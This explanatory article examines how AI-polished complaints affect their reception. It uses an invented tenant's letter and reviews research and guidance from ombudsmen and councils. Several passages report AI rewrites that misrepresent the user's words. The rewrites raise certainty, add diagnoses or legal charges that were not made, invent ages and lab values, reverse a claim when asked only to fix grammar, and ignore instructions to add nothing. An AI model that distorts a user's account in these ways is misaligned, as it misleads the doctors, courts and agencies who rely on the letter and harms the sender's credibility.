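# How AI-polished complaints affect a person's credibility with doctors, courts and agencies

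## What happens when an assistant rewrites a complaint

People with a complaint about a landlord, hospital or public office increasingly ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot to rewrite it before they send it. The practice is common enough that some councils now publish advice on it. AI assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce new text a word or so at a time. The user pastes in a rough draft, asks for something clearer or more professional, and gets a fluent letter within seconds. The doctor, judge, official or case handler who receives the letter has usually never seen the rough draft.

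Institutional uptake means whether anyone at the institution reads the statement, understands it, believes it and acts on it. A rewrite can help with one of these and hurt another, for example by making a letter easier to understand but harder to believe.

### The tenant in the damp flat

Take an invented case. A tenant lives in a damp flat and has started to get breathless. The tenant has to write to the council about the repairs, to a doctor about the breathing and, if nothing happens, to a tribunal. The first draft of the complaint is an own-words account, meaning a description of events as the person would tell it themselves:

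> The back bedroom wall has been wet since about the second week of November and it's gone mouldy. I rang repairs on the 14th and a man came on the 21st and wiped it off but it was back in a week. I sleep in there because my son has the other room. I get out of breath on the stairs now which I never used to, mornings are worst. Might be the mould, I don't know. I was better at my sister's at Christmas, I was there four days. I rang again on 6 January and nobody's rung back. I just want someone to find out where the water is coming from.

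As a letter this has faults. The second phone call turns up long after the first, with the stairs and the sister in between, and the request comes at the very end. A clear edit repairs that sort of thing. It improves order, grammar and plainness and leaves the facts, and how strongly the person put them, unchanged:

> I am asking the council to find out where the water in my back bedroom wall is coming from. The wall has been wet since about the second week of November and has gone mouldy. I rang repairs on 14 November. A man came on 21 November and wiped the mould off, but it was back in a week. I rang again on 6 January and nobody has rung back. I sleep in that room because my son has the other one. I now get out of breath on the stairs, which I never used to, and mornings are worst. I was better when I stayed at my sister's for four days at Christmas. It might be the mould, but I don't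 know.

An inflated edit adds grand claims, legal or technical vocabulary, drama or length beyond what the person said:

> I am writing to formally raise a matter of the utmost gravity. Despite my repeated efforts to engage with your department, toxic mould continues to proliferate throughout my home, constituting a flagrant breach of your statutory obligations and demonstrating wilful negligence. As a direct result, I now suffer from chronic respiratory disease with persistent dyspnoea, leaving my family in constant fear. This is not merely a maintenance issue; it is a profound failure of care. I demand immediate remediation, failing which I shall pursue every available legal remedy.

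| Change | The tenant's own words | The inflated edit |
|---|---|---|
| Added diagnosis | "I get out of breath on the stairs" | "chronic respiratory disease with persistent dyspnoea" |
| Added certainty about the cause | "Might be the mould, I don't know" | "As a direct result" |
| Added legal charge | "nobody's rung back" | "flagrant breach of your statutory obligations", "wilful negligence" |
| Wider claim | The back bedroom wall | "throughout my home" |
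| Added drama | Nothing | "constant fear" |
| Lost dates | 14 November, 21 November, 6 January | "repeated efforts" |
| Lost detail | The man who wiped the mould off; the bad mornings; four better days at the sister's | Nothing |
| Blurred request | Find out where the water is coming from | "immediate remediation" |

The added diagnosis is an example of pseudo-clinical wording, which replaces what a person felt or saw with medical or psychological terms that no clinician's finding supports. "Dyspnoea" is only the medical word for breathlessness, so it mostly changes how the tenant sounds. "Chronic respiratory disease" is worse because no doctor has diagnosed it. The rewrite also omits the four days at the sister's, which a doctor may well want to know about, since breathing that eases away from the flat suggests a cause in the flat.

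Fidelity is how far a rewrite says only what the person said and would stand behind when questioned. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) offers a usable test, which is to look for a situation that the source permits and the rewrite rules out. If a tenant says "might be the mould" and the rewrite says "as a direct result", the rewrite rules out a heart problem that the tenant's words allowed. Nobody needs to know what is actually wrong with the tenant to apply the test.

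Changes of this kind are easy to miss when the surrounding text has changed too. Kaliutau made one such change in each of 80 passages, for example replacing "often" with "always", and asked four language models whether the altered passage kept its meaning. When the rest of the passage was unchanged, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73. When another model had reworded the surrounding sentences, it wrongly approved 60 of 77. All four models did worse when the surrounding sentences were reworded, and all four improved when they had a short checklist of things to compare, such as frequency and certainty. The study didn't test people, so the result applies only by analogy to the tenant rereading their own letter, though it's hard to see why the tenant would find the task easier.

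### Where the changes come from

Some features of the inflated letter are common in AI writing. For *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic papers. They asked the models to continue each text in the same style, then compared the results with what the human had written next. GPT-4o used present participial clauses (like those beginning "constituting" and "leaving" in the inflated letter) at 5.3 times the human rate. It used nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "remediation", at 2.1 times the human rate. The raw versions of Llama 3, which simply continue a text, stayed fairly close to human habits, but the versions with instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, did not. These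 findings may not hold for complaints rewritten today, because the models are now old and were continuing texts rather than rewriting them.

*Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026) is closer to the tenant's situation. In this study, three much newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rewrote 300 personal stories, many of them from online forums. When the models were asked to improve a story and preserve its meaning, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while emotion words rose by 14%. Connectives such as "because" became rarer and abstract nouns such as "situation" more common. Clauses reporting what somebody did or saw also became rarer. That may be the most damaging change for a complaint, because the council can check a statement such as "a man came on the 21st and wiped it off". Asking the models merely to "rewrite" had much the same effect,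 but the size of the changes varied by model, with GPT-5.4's on average less than half the size of Gemini's.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' edits of 86 student essays from 2021 with the students' own revisions. The students barely altered their mix of word types, typically by less than 5% for any one type. Three models told to make minimal edits to the same drafts used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, and that "perhaps" America was not ready. Claude Haiku, given the expert's comments and told to edit for grammar, reversed the claim to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and dropped the "perhaps". *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*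 (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) describes a similar contrast, in which models scatter edits across a text and notably change its meaning, while human editors tend to make self-contained changes that preserve it.

The tenant's added diagnosis has a close real counterpart. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports. One report gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting lung condition, as one possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, and the paraphrase from Qwen3 (8B) dropped the hedge and simply attributed the finding to the disease. Depending on the model, 24% to 38% of the paraphrased radiology sentences came out more or less certain than the original. Across the rewriting tasks most models were 1.5 to 2 times likelier to raise certainty than to lower it. Repetition can make this worse. One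 Claude model had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical examples after a single pass and 40% after five, which matters for anyone who keeps going back to ask for another draft. (A language model did the scoring. It tracked the average human verdict better than a typical single annotator did, but the annotators agreed with one another only loosely.)

Asking a model to rewrite a patient's account in clinical style seems to lead it to invent details. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, asked small open models to turn patients' stories into clinical vignettes, the compact case summaries used in medical exams, without adding anything. Among stories in which patients described their illness through money worries or family traditions, 34% of the rewrites gave a numerical age that was not in the story, with a median error of eight years. Between 19% and 29%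 contained a vital sign, laboratory value or dose that was not in the story. The models supplied such details because vignettes normally include them. The stories were synthetic and the largest model had 24 billion parameters, so a leading commercial assistant may well invent less. The same rewriting also made the models' answers to medical questions about these stories more accurate, by 3.9 percentage points on average.

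The evidence that rewriting removes dates is weaker. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) compared 3,000 passages from research papers with versions that GPT-3.5 had improved, and found dates more often in the originals. They connect this with the model's tendency to remove references, so the finding is little direct evidence that a rewritten complaint would lose the dates of repair visits. The 20 researchers who read pairs of these passages also tended to find the improved version clearer.

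Even so, rewrites don't usually say something else altogether. On an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, van Nuenen's rewrites scored between 0.84 and 0.90 against their originals, while random pairs of texts scored 0.22. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues, whose analysis of more than 880,000 texts is summarised in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), also found that models make writing styles more alike without changing the overall meaning. Much of the apparent conflict with Abdulhai and colleagues probably arises from what the rewrites were compared with. Van Nuenen found that a rewrite is much closer to its source than an unrelated text is, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues found that it strays further than a human revision would. The stricter comparison with human revisions seems right for a complaint, where details matter. The tenant's draft and the inflated letter are both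 about mould in a flat and somebody who struggles to breathe, but only one contains a date.

Polishing also changes what a reader can tell about the sender. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, took messages that people had already rated for traits such as hostility, politeness and distress, had four open models polish them, and measured how well automatic classifiers could still recover the ratings. Topic was almost fully preserved. Hostility became harder to detect the more a model rewrote, with 9.7 percentage points of the signal lost for each additional 10% of the text changed. Llama-3.1-8B changed 36% of the text and kept 42% of the hostility signal, while Qwen3-14B changed only 10% and kept nearly all of it. Losing the swearing probably does a complainant no harm. But Llama's polishing also made calm writers seem more distressed than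 they were, which would make it harder for an office that tries to help the most desperate people first to identify them.

### What one council tells people

Bradford Council's *Guidance on using AI to write your complaint* says AI tools can help people present their concerns, but warns that they can also make mistakes or include incorrect information, exaggerate or overcomplicate the issues, refer to laws or rules incorrectly, remove the writer's personal voice, and overlook important personal circumstances. The inflated letter has most of these problems in its five sentences. The guidance is practical advice and cites no figures, but *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, an article from CMS, a law firm that advises organisations on handling complaints, also mentions inaccurate law, as well as length and a forceful tone.

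Bradford prefers to hear from people directly, in their own words, "where possible", but promises to treat all complaints equally, "no matter how they are written". For people who want help from an assistant, it supplies sample prompts that tell the tool to put events in date order, describe what happened in simple language, not exaggerate the impact, and add no facts, legal references or arguments. One includes the line "Only use the information I have provided."

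That is a request for a clear edit, which is surely better than asking for something "stronger", though how well it works is less certain. In van Nuenen's experiment, an instruction to preserve the author's voice reduced the average shift by about a third. Belem and colleagues found that prompts reduced the distortion of certainty without removing it. In Singh and colleagues' study, models invented ages despite an explicit instruction to add nothing. So the council's other advice, to read the result carefully before sending it, still matters.

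Preference training may be part of the reason an assistant inflates a letter when nobody asked it to. Developers have people, or models standing in for them, judge which of two answers is better, then train the assistant to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Raters usually judge the draft without seeing the institution's decision. *RLHS* (2025) makes the same point about advice chatbots, which are typically trained on how satisfied users are at the time, not on how things turn out for them.

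The models that stand in for human judges also have biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared such models' preferences with people's, using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. On jargon and on vagueness, the preferences of the models used for training differed from the human majority's more than half the time, and they tended to favour the jargon and the vagueness. The answers covered topics like the benefits of exercise, so applying this result to a complaint about a damp flat is an inference, though a fairly natural one. An assistant whose training rewarded "hemodynamic homeostasis" over "healthy blood pressure" might be expected to write "dyspnoea" instead of "shortness of breath".

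People draw three conclusions from letters like the tenant's. Some think polish helps people be heard, since officials can act only on a complaint that makes sense, and many people with a good case write badly. Others think polish makes the sender less credible, because the reader finds borrowed diagnoses and legal threats instead of checkable facts and starts to doubt the rest. Others blame readers who judge a complaint by its style, which can amount to what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, where a speaker is given less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about who they are.

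## The case for polish: it helps people who write badly to be heard

People who left school early or are writing in a second language often can't write as clear and orderly a complaint as someone who drafts reports for a living or can pay a solicitor, even if the bank or landlord has treated them both equally badly. When an official misses the point of their muddled letter, they lose for a reason unrelated to the merits of the case. An AI assistant offers them a cheap version of the help that the others have always had.

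If this is right, a complaint should succeed more often when it is polished, and many of those who gain should be people who would otherwise have lost. The best evidence on both points comes from Americans' complaints about banks, lenders and other financial companies.

### A million complaints about financial companies

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, forwards each complaint to the company concerned. The company usually answers within 15 days and records whether it gave money, other relief (such as new account terms) or only an explanation. So the final reader is a complaint handler at the company.

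In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) analysed 1,134,512 of these complaints, sent between March 2015 and March 2024. They classed a complaint as likely AI if a commercial AI detector scored it 99% or higher. The likely-AI share stayed close to zero until OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and reached 9.8% by March 2024.

Among complaints sent after ChatGPT's release, companies gave relief to 49.3% of the likely-AI ones and 39.9% of the likely-human ones (those scoring 5% or lower). This gap of 9.4 percentage points doesn't establish that AI helped, because people who used ChatGPT in 2023 may have been more persistent than other complainants, or may have complained about problems that companies fix more readily. The second possibility does seem to matter, since the association fell to roughly 5 points when Shin and colleagues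 allowed for the type of issue and the date.

That still leaves differences between people that no database records. To account for them, Shin and colleagues used instrumental variables, a method for estimating cause and effect without an experiment. It requires something that makes people more likely to use AI but has no other bearing on whether a company grants relief. They chose two features of the complainant's zip code: the share of households with internet access, and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use. People need a connection to use ChatGPT, and people who struggle with English have more reason to want it. Complaint handlers have no obvious reason to consider either feature when deciding whether to grant relief.

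The calculation then has two steps:

1. Predict how likely each complaint is to be AI-written, using the two features of the area and other known facts. The gap between the prediction and what the person actually did, called the residual, reflects whatever else drew that person towards AI or put them off it.
2. Estimate the chance of relief from AI use and the residual together. Hidden differences between users and non-users should then show up in the residual, leaving a cleaner estimate for AI itself.

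Both steps control for the month, state, financial product, type of issue, and the area's income, education and employment. The second also includes a numerical summary of what each complaint is about. With this method, AI use raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 4.9 to 8.9).

The residual also mattered, because people whose unmeasured characteristics made them more likely to use AI were, on average, less likely to get relief without it. This would explain why the estimate is higher than the 5 points that remained after the simpler adjustment, though the two calculations also control for different things.

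The method fails if internet access or language affects relief in some way other than through ChatGPT use. For example, companies might treat customers in well-connected areas better. Shin and colleagues therefore ran a falsification test on 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. If there were another effect, the two features should have predicted relief in those years too, but neither did.

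### How much weight the estimate can bear

The direction of this result seems more reliable than its size. An earlier version, *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2025), put the gain at 10.28 points. Its falsification test also went less well, because areas with less internet access had slightly higher relief rates even before ChatGPT. That association disappeared in the published version, which also controls for what the complaints are about. With a linear model and a different way of calculating the residual, the 2025 estimate was about 30 points, which is hard to believe. When Shin and colleagues compared complaints only within the same company, the main coefficient fell by more than half. The estimated effect stayed positive throughout, but it varied so much that it is less precise than the interval from 4.9 to 8.9 suggests.

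In one supporting analysis, the share of complaints that won relief after ChatGPT's release rose by 5.7 percentage points more in areas where somebody had sent a likely-AI complaint than in areas where nobody had. Shin and colleagues count this in favour of their conclusion, but it seems too large to be the same effect. If a tenth of an area's complaints are AI-written and AI raises each one's chance of relief by 7 points, the area's average should rise by only 0.7 points. Even if AI use was twice as common as the detector indicated, something else would have to explain most of the rise, and it may also have affected the main estimate.

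These findings depend on the detector, Winston AI, which Shin and colleagues tested on 100 complaints written before ChatGPT and on versions of the same complaints that ChatGPT had edited. The median score was 0.4% for the originals and 99.7% for the edited versions, a good separation. But a quarter of the edited versions scored below 96%, so the 99% threshold misses at least that many.

A light edit that keeps most of a person's wording is presumably harder to detect than a letter that AI wrote almost from scratch. If so, the CFPB result mainly concerns heavily rewritten letters, some of which were probably inflated. This counts against the view that polish usually makes people less credible. If companies had penalized inflated letters heavily, likely-AI complaints shouldn't have done better overall, unless the clear, uninflated ones did very well.

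The database records only what companies did, though, and a company can act on a complaint without believing it. It might refund a small fee because a formal letter suggests the customer won't give up, and arguing would cost more than the fee. A council deciding whether to open up a wall, or a doctor deciding what to test for, can't settle the matter with a small refund. The result is good evidence about how companies act on complaints, which is only one part of institutional uptake.

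### The same facts in better words

AI can also change the content of a complaint, such as by citing the relevant law, and a numerical summary of the text may not capture that. To isolate the effect of wording, Shin and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 1,010 participants. Participants imagined that they were handling complaints for a financial institution, read about five real complaints, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money. ChatGPT had edited some of the complaints, but participants were not told which.

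For the first two experiments, ChatGPT edited 20 complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional. Shin and colleagues chose these goals because 212 people in a pilot study rated them highest among the changes they would want ChatGPT to make to a complaint. Making it more assertive ranked much lower. The third experiment used a new set of 50 complaints, edited for clarity and kept to about the same length as the originals.

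| Experiment | Readers | Aim of the edit | Average gain on the 1–7 scale | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 people from an online panel | Clarity, coherence or professionalism | 0.31 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| 2 | 303 graduates who had worked in finance | Clarity, coherence or professionalism | 0.32 | 0.16 to 0.49 |
| 3 | 406 people who had worked in finance | Clarity, at matched length | 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.31 |

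A third of a point on a seven-point scale sounds like very little. Another pilot study gives it some context. Participants there rated old complaints without knowing how the companies had responded, and gave an average of 4.75 to those that had won money and 4.20 to those that hadn't. The edits in the first two experiments were therefore worth rather more than half the difference between a typical winning complaint and a typical losing one. (This is only a rough comparison, since the complaints weren't the same.)

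It's less clear which kind of improvement caused the gain. In the first experiment, edits for professionalism produced a gain of 0.38, compared with 0.26 for clarity and 0.28 for coherence, but the uncertainty around each figure is larger than the differences between them. Each kind of edit also made complaints seem clearer, more coherent and more professional. The smaller gain in the third experiment may mean that extra length explained some of the effect in the first two, or just that the new complaints had less to fix.

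These edits were close to a clear edit of the complaint from the tenant in the damp flat. ChatGPT had instructions to improve the presentation, and for the first two experiments Shin and colleagues chose the shortest suitable complaints, which leave less room for details to go missing. Nobody tested a version inflated with a new diagnosis or an accusation of wilful negligence, so the experiments only support tidying up a complaint.

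The readers were also only playing the role of complaint handlers, with no account records to check and no budget to protect. A real handler who can see that the bank charged the fee twice may hardly notice the prose. In one of the earlier experiments, Shin and colleagues asked 400 people with finance experience to rate each complaint's clarity or professionalism before deciding on compensation, and the gain from editing rose to 1.01 points. People who have just been thinking about style seem to reward it more, so people busy with the facts of the case might reward it less.

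The CFPB data stop in March 2024, when complaint handlers had much less reason than they do now to suspect that a chatbot had written a fluent letter. Shin and colleagues think companies probably weren't using AI detectors systematically then, and expect them to adapt as AI use spreads. Some of the benefit should survive, because a complaint in date order is easier to follow however many other people send one. But if handlers were rewarding professional prose because it seemed to come from a capable and determined customer, that part of the benefit should shrink once everybody's prose looks professional. Complaint offices already say that AI submissions make their work harder.

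### Insurance appeals: many wins, few comparisons

US health insurance should be a good place to look for newer evidence, because patients can appeal when an insurer refuses to pay, and the result is usually a plain yes or no. *AI vs. AI* (Vollers, 2025) describes several businesses and nonprofits that now offer patients AI tools for these appeals, while states try to restrain insurers' own use of AI.

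*How AI Helped a Woman Overcome Health Insurance Company Gridlock* describes an arthritis patient named Braunagel, whose insurer refused for six months to cover her treatment, despite two formal appeals and four letters of medical necessity. Her doctors then turned to Claimable, a company that uses AI to prepare appeals, and she eventually got the treatment. AI seems to have succeeded here after professional help had failed.

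In other cases something besides the writing may have made the difference. According to iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025), a patient named Reisen got approval for a drug on her third appeal. Counterforce Health, a free service, had generated an 11-page letter for that appeal, but Reisen sent the letter to Pennsylvania's insurance regulator. *AI Fights Insurance Denials* (2025) describes another patient, Nixdorf, whose letter also went to North Carolina's governor and attorney general and to officials at three federal bodies. Two days later the insurer approved the drug and apologised for a nine-month wait. An insurer might well respond to that list of recipients however the letter was written. An assistant that tells people where to send copies does help them, but not by improving their writing.

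The companies' own success rates don't settle the question either. Claimable's co-founder puts its rate at 80%, according to TIME (2026), while PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* gives a figure of about three in four. GrepBeat's *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* (2025) reported Counterforce's claim that more than 50% of its appeals succeeded, compared with 40% of appeals in general. But in February 2026, Counterforce's co-founder Neal Shah told the HealthWell Foundation (2026) that up to 75% of all appeals succeed. A success rate of just over 50% would be poor by comparison.

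Both baselines could be right for somebody, because results vary enormously between types of plan:

- On the marketplaces where Americans buy their own cover, insurers upheld 66% of the denials that patients appealed in 2024, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, so about a third of appeals succeeded.
- Patients won about half of their appeals against refusals of advance approval in 2025, and up to nine in ten in some plans, according to a Bloomberg analysis that Potter (2026), in *Half of Denials Get Reversed*, summarises.
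- In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public scheme for older Americans, 80.7% of appeals in 2024 succeeded at least partly, a KFF figure that IntuitionLabs cites.

An 80% success rate could therefore be well above average or about average, depending on who is appealing and for what. Claimable also covers only a limited list of conditions and treatments and charges about $50 an appeal, so its customers may well have better cases than most. A fair test would compare AI-written appeals with patients' own appeals to the same insurer for the same treatment, and none of these figures comes from such a comparison.

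The general trend in appeals is also weak evidence that AI helps. Healthcare Dive reports on a study in the medical journal JAMA, which found that the share of appealed denials overturned in New York rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025. That period starts more than three years before ChatGPT was released, and insurers making more bad decisions would produce the same rise.

Researchers have also tested the quality of AI letters written for doctors to send. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 11.98 out of 12 on letters asking insurers to approve treatment. Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues assessed ChatGPT-5's letters for 29 kidney-care scenarios in *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* (2026). McCarthy, Ramalingam and colleagues had four models write appeals for a simulated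 radiology case in *Decreasing Administrative Effort Related to Non-Approval of Image-guidED Procedures* (2026). These studies measured how good the letters looked to reviewers, but none measured whether insurers approved the requests.

The letters in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* earned near-perfect scores but lacked six categories of administrative content, which would have to come from other records. KFF found that marketplace insurers gave administrative reasons for 25% of denied claims and a lack of medical necessity for only 5%. The comparison is loose because KFF's figures cover refusals to pay claims, not refusals of advance approval, but it suggests that a well-written medical argument often doesn't address the reason for a denial.

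### People who would not have written at all

For many people, the realistic alternative to a polished letter is no letter, rather than the rough one considered so far. KFF found that marketplace patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, although about a third of the appeals succeeded. Suppose an assistant persuades someone to appeal who would otherwise have given up. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal anyway, so this person's chance of success might be only half the usual one. Even then, it would rise from zero to about 17%, which is more than double the gain that Shin and colleagues estimate for complaints that people did send.

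There are indirect signs that this is happening. *Generative complaints* uses freedom of information requests to show that a broad range of UK complaint bodies, including the ombudsmen for housing and for local government, have been receiving more cases. None of these bodies seems to have analysed AI's part in the increase, and people may just have more to complain about. Still, chatbots will tell people which organisation to contact and then offer to draft the complaint, so it would be surprising if they had no effect. The case numbers can't show whether AI-assisted complaints are more likely to succeed.

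Some people without a lawyer have also won in court after preparing their case with a chatbot. These wins are even harder to credit to good wording than successful insurance appeals, because the chatbot may also have found the rule that decided the case, explained a deadline or identified the right form. They are also anecdotes, and nobody can work out a success rate without knowing about the losses. They are still plausible evidence for the wider argument, because somebody who can't afford a lawyer might otherwise miss the deadline or give in.

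### Does AI make people more equal?

An experiment from before ChatGPT gives some idea of how much AI can help a weak writer. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, wrote the rest. They report in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that legislators replied to the AI emails only about 2 percentage points less often. Reply rates were nearly identical on gun control and health policy, but about 4 points lower for the AI emails on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

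Kreps and Kriner wanted to know whether fake letters could mislead politicians, and the senders were not real constituents with real problems. Near parity with the human writers isn't a gain in itself, but those writers were university students, who presumably write better than many people with a complaint. For someone who writes much worse, coming within 2 points of a student would be an improvement. GPT-3 also made mistakes that could reveal an email was machine-written. One email introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, a single father, and at least one legislator noticed.

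The CFPB data bear more directly on equality. AI use rose first in the areas where the most people speak another language at home. Together with the negative residual, this indicates that people with poor prospects were likelier to use AI. Shin and colleagues conclude that AI acts as an equaliser, with the largest gains going to people who would otherwise struggle. The data don't show that each of these people gained more from AI than a confident writer would have, though they may well have, since a good writer's letter needs less repair. By 2024 AI use had evened out across areas, so AI can keep narrowing the gap only if these people gain more from it than others do.

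The argument is also weaker for people without internet access. The same calculation that showed more AI use in areas with many non-English speakers showed less in areas where fewer households were online. Shin and colleagues suggest that the CFPB could build AI help into its complaint form, which would at least reach people who can get to the form but don't know how to use a chatbot. They also suggest that regulators check whether companies treat complaints with similar facts alike, however well written they are. And they warn companies against dismissing complaints because AI helped write them, since that would most harm the customers least able to complain without it.

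## The case against polish: complaint offices find inflated letters harder to use and easier to distrust

Ombudsmen investigate complaints about public bodies or companies, generally after the organisation has had a chance to put things right. Their staff need the facts in a letter because they usually have to find out what happened, whereas a bank can refund a fee just to end a dispute.

An inflated letter can bury the facts, so that complaint staff take longer to find them or look into the wrong thing. It can also resemble the letters of a small group of exceptionally difficult complainants, whom staff learn to be wary of. Staff might then apply a credibility discount, meaning they believe a statement less because of its style or who they think wrote it. Complaint offices describe the problem of buried facts at length, but the evidence about resemblance is less direct because it comes from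 guidance and research on difficult complainants rather than AI.

### Facts that get buried

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, gives one of the fuller accounts. Its investigators assess each case first, and a customer or firm that disagrees can ask an ombudsman for a final decision. From a small early sample, the service estimated that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of the responses to these initial assessments. That is a share of the responses, not of all complaints, and the sample presumably includes many people who thought the investigator had got it wrong, since people who are happy with an assessment have little to write about.

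Some of the responses in the sample may have been more coherent because of AI. But the service has also received submissions that were far too long, made little sense or relied on laws and past decisions that don't exist, and its caseworkers have to check all of that. In some types of case, heavy AI use has gone along with more entrenched positions, which affects how many cases go on to an ombudsman. It's hard to know what causes what here. A chatbot that tells people they have an excellent case could well make them dig in, but people who have already dug in also have more reason to ask a chatbot for help. (Some of them will be right to press on, too.)

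*AI-written complaints too long and often wrong, ombudsman says* reports that a Google AI summary suggested up to 90% of cases "can result in success if people persist". Karen Stevens, New Zealand's insurance ombudsman, calls this misleading. Stevens's scheme has also received 300-page complaints, which case managers have to dig through to find the real issue.

The UK service's longest examples, at about 200 pages, came from professional representatives replying to provisional decisions of six to eight pages. These submissions are poor evidence of what an ordinary person's AI-assisted letter looks like. They still serve customers badly, and the representatives can take up to 30% of any award.

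Ireland's Office of the Ombudsman reports in its *Policy on the Use of AI tools to prepare material for correspondence* that longer AI-informed documents often lack the clear information its staff need, and that these cases generally take longer. According to the Queensland Ombudsman's *Using AI tools for complaints*, a complaint needs to describe the action or decision, name the agency responsible and explain the complainant's direct interest in the matter. It doesn't need to mention legislation or case law.

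The tenant's inflated letter does badly by that standard. A handler would have to write back to find out which repair failed and when.

Extra material can also stop a case altogether. In *Case Study*, ISCAS, which handles complaints about private healthcare in the UK, describes a patient who used AI to help write a complaint about a provider. The provider had to respond to many additional points and struggled to identify the main ones. The two sides never agreed on which issues to investigate, so nobody could investigate the patient's original concerns. Daniel Cusani, deputy head of an English grammar school, had a similar problem with a 58-page complaint about exams. He told Schools Week, in *Huge rise in parent complaints driven by AI, headteachers warn*, that the main source of the complaint and what the parents wanted done got lost in it.

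An office may also answer the letter without addressing the person's real concerns. Croydon Council's *Using AI to help you with your complaint* describes cases where people didn't understand the council's response because their genuine concerns had got lost in the AI-assisted version. The council also warns that AI can mask people's vulnerabilities. It doesn't explain how, but perhaps a fluent letter full of legal terms hides signs that its writer struggles with reading, is frightened or is ill. A handler who noticed those signs in a rougher letter might telephone instead of sending four pages of policy.

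Antonia Spinks, who runs a group of English schools, told Schools Week that families who complain in inflamed language are often struggling with something the school didn't know about, such as the cost of living or support for a child with special needs. This fits Chen and Chen's finding that polishing can distort the signs of distress in a message, although Spinks is describing only a handful of families.

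None of these offices has published figures on how much longer AI-assisted complaints take to handle, or how often they obscure the real issue. But a financial ombudsman, an insurance scheme, a London council and a public-service ombudsman in another country all describe much the same problem. They do different work under different rules, so they are probably not all just objecting to change.

### The letters that staff notice

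Still, these accounts almost certainly make AI help look worse than it is. Staff can only complain about AI when they recognise it, and they recognise it mostly by its faults. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026), a guideline for public agencies, lists the signs to look for:

- very formal or legal language
- a rigid structure
- repeated phrases
- long or complex sentences
- laws or policies that don't clearly relate to the problem
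- factual errors
- a leftover "[insert information]" that the sender forgot to fill in

The clear edit of the tenant's letter has hardly any of these. A handler would probably think the tenant just writes plainly, and would never cite the letter as an example of an AI complaint. So an ombudsman's description of the trouble with AI complaints mainly fits inflated ones.

Several of the same offices also see benefits. The Financial Ombudsman Service recognises that AI can help people who have difficulty expressing themselves in writing, and that clear, accurate submissions help its staff resolve complaints. In *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, its chief operating officer, Marc Harris (2026), says AI can also help people with neurodevelopmental conditions. Carolyn Ellis-Gage, who runs a special school where many parents have very low literacy, told Schools Week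 that AI had been "quite enabling" for them. These remarks support the case for polish, but only when it leaves the facts of the complaint intact.

### Prompts from the people who read the letters

Like Bradford, Ombudsman Western Australia has written a short prompt for people to paste into an assistant. It begins "Write a complaint to the [agency]" and asks for something "which is simple, clear and explains in my own voice" what happened. The user fills in the events, then completes a second sentence that starts "Explain that I want". The complaint therefore covers what a handler most needs to know, which is what went wrong and what the person wants done about it.

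The prompt includes no instruction to add nothing, but some others do. A prompt in Dover District Council's *Using artificial intelligence (AI) to help write your complaint* rules out new information and legal terms. One in the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Using AI to help write your complaint* forbids invented facts and specifies a letter that is "not too formal". (This ombudsman handles complaints about the NHS in England and UK government departments.) Assistants readily add things, so the longer prompts seem safer, even though models sometimes ignore such instructions.

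One prompt could make matters worse. Croydon Council (2026) and the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman both suggest asking the assistant to explain how events affected the person's life, with the instruction "Make sure each impact is connected to what went wrong." This is sensible if the person knows the cause, but the tenant doesn't know whether the mould caused the breathlessness. An assistant that follows the instruction has to connect the two, and the easiest way is to drop "might be the mould, I don't know". The offices presumably want to keep out irrelevant grievances, and an extra line telling the assistant to keep any doubt about the cause wouldn't interfere with that.

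### Delay for the sender, and for everybody else

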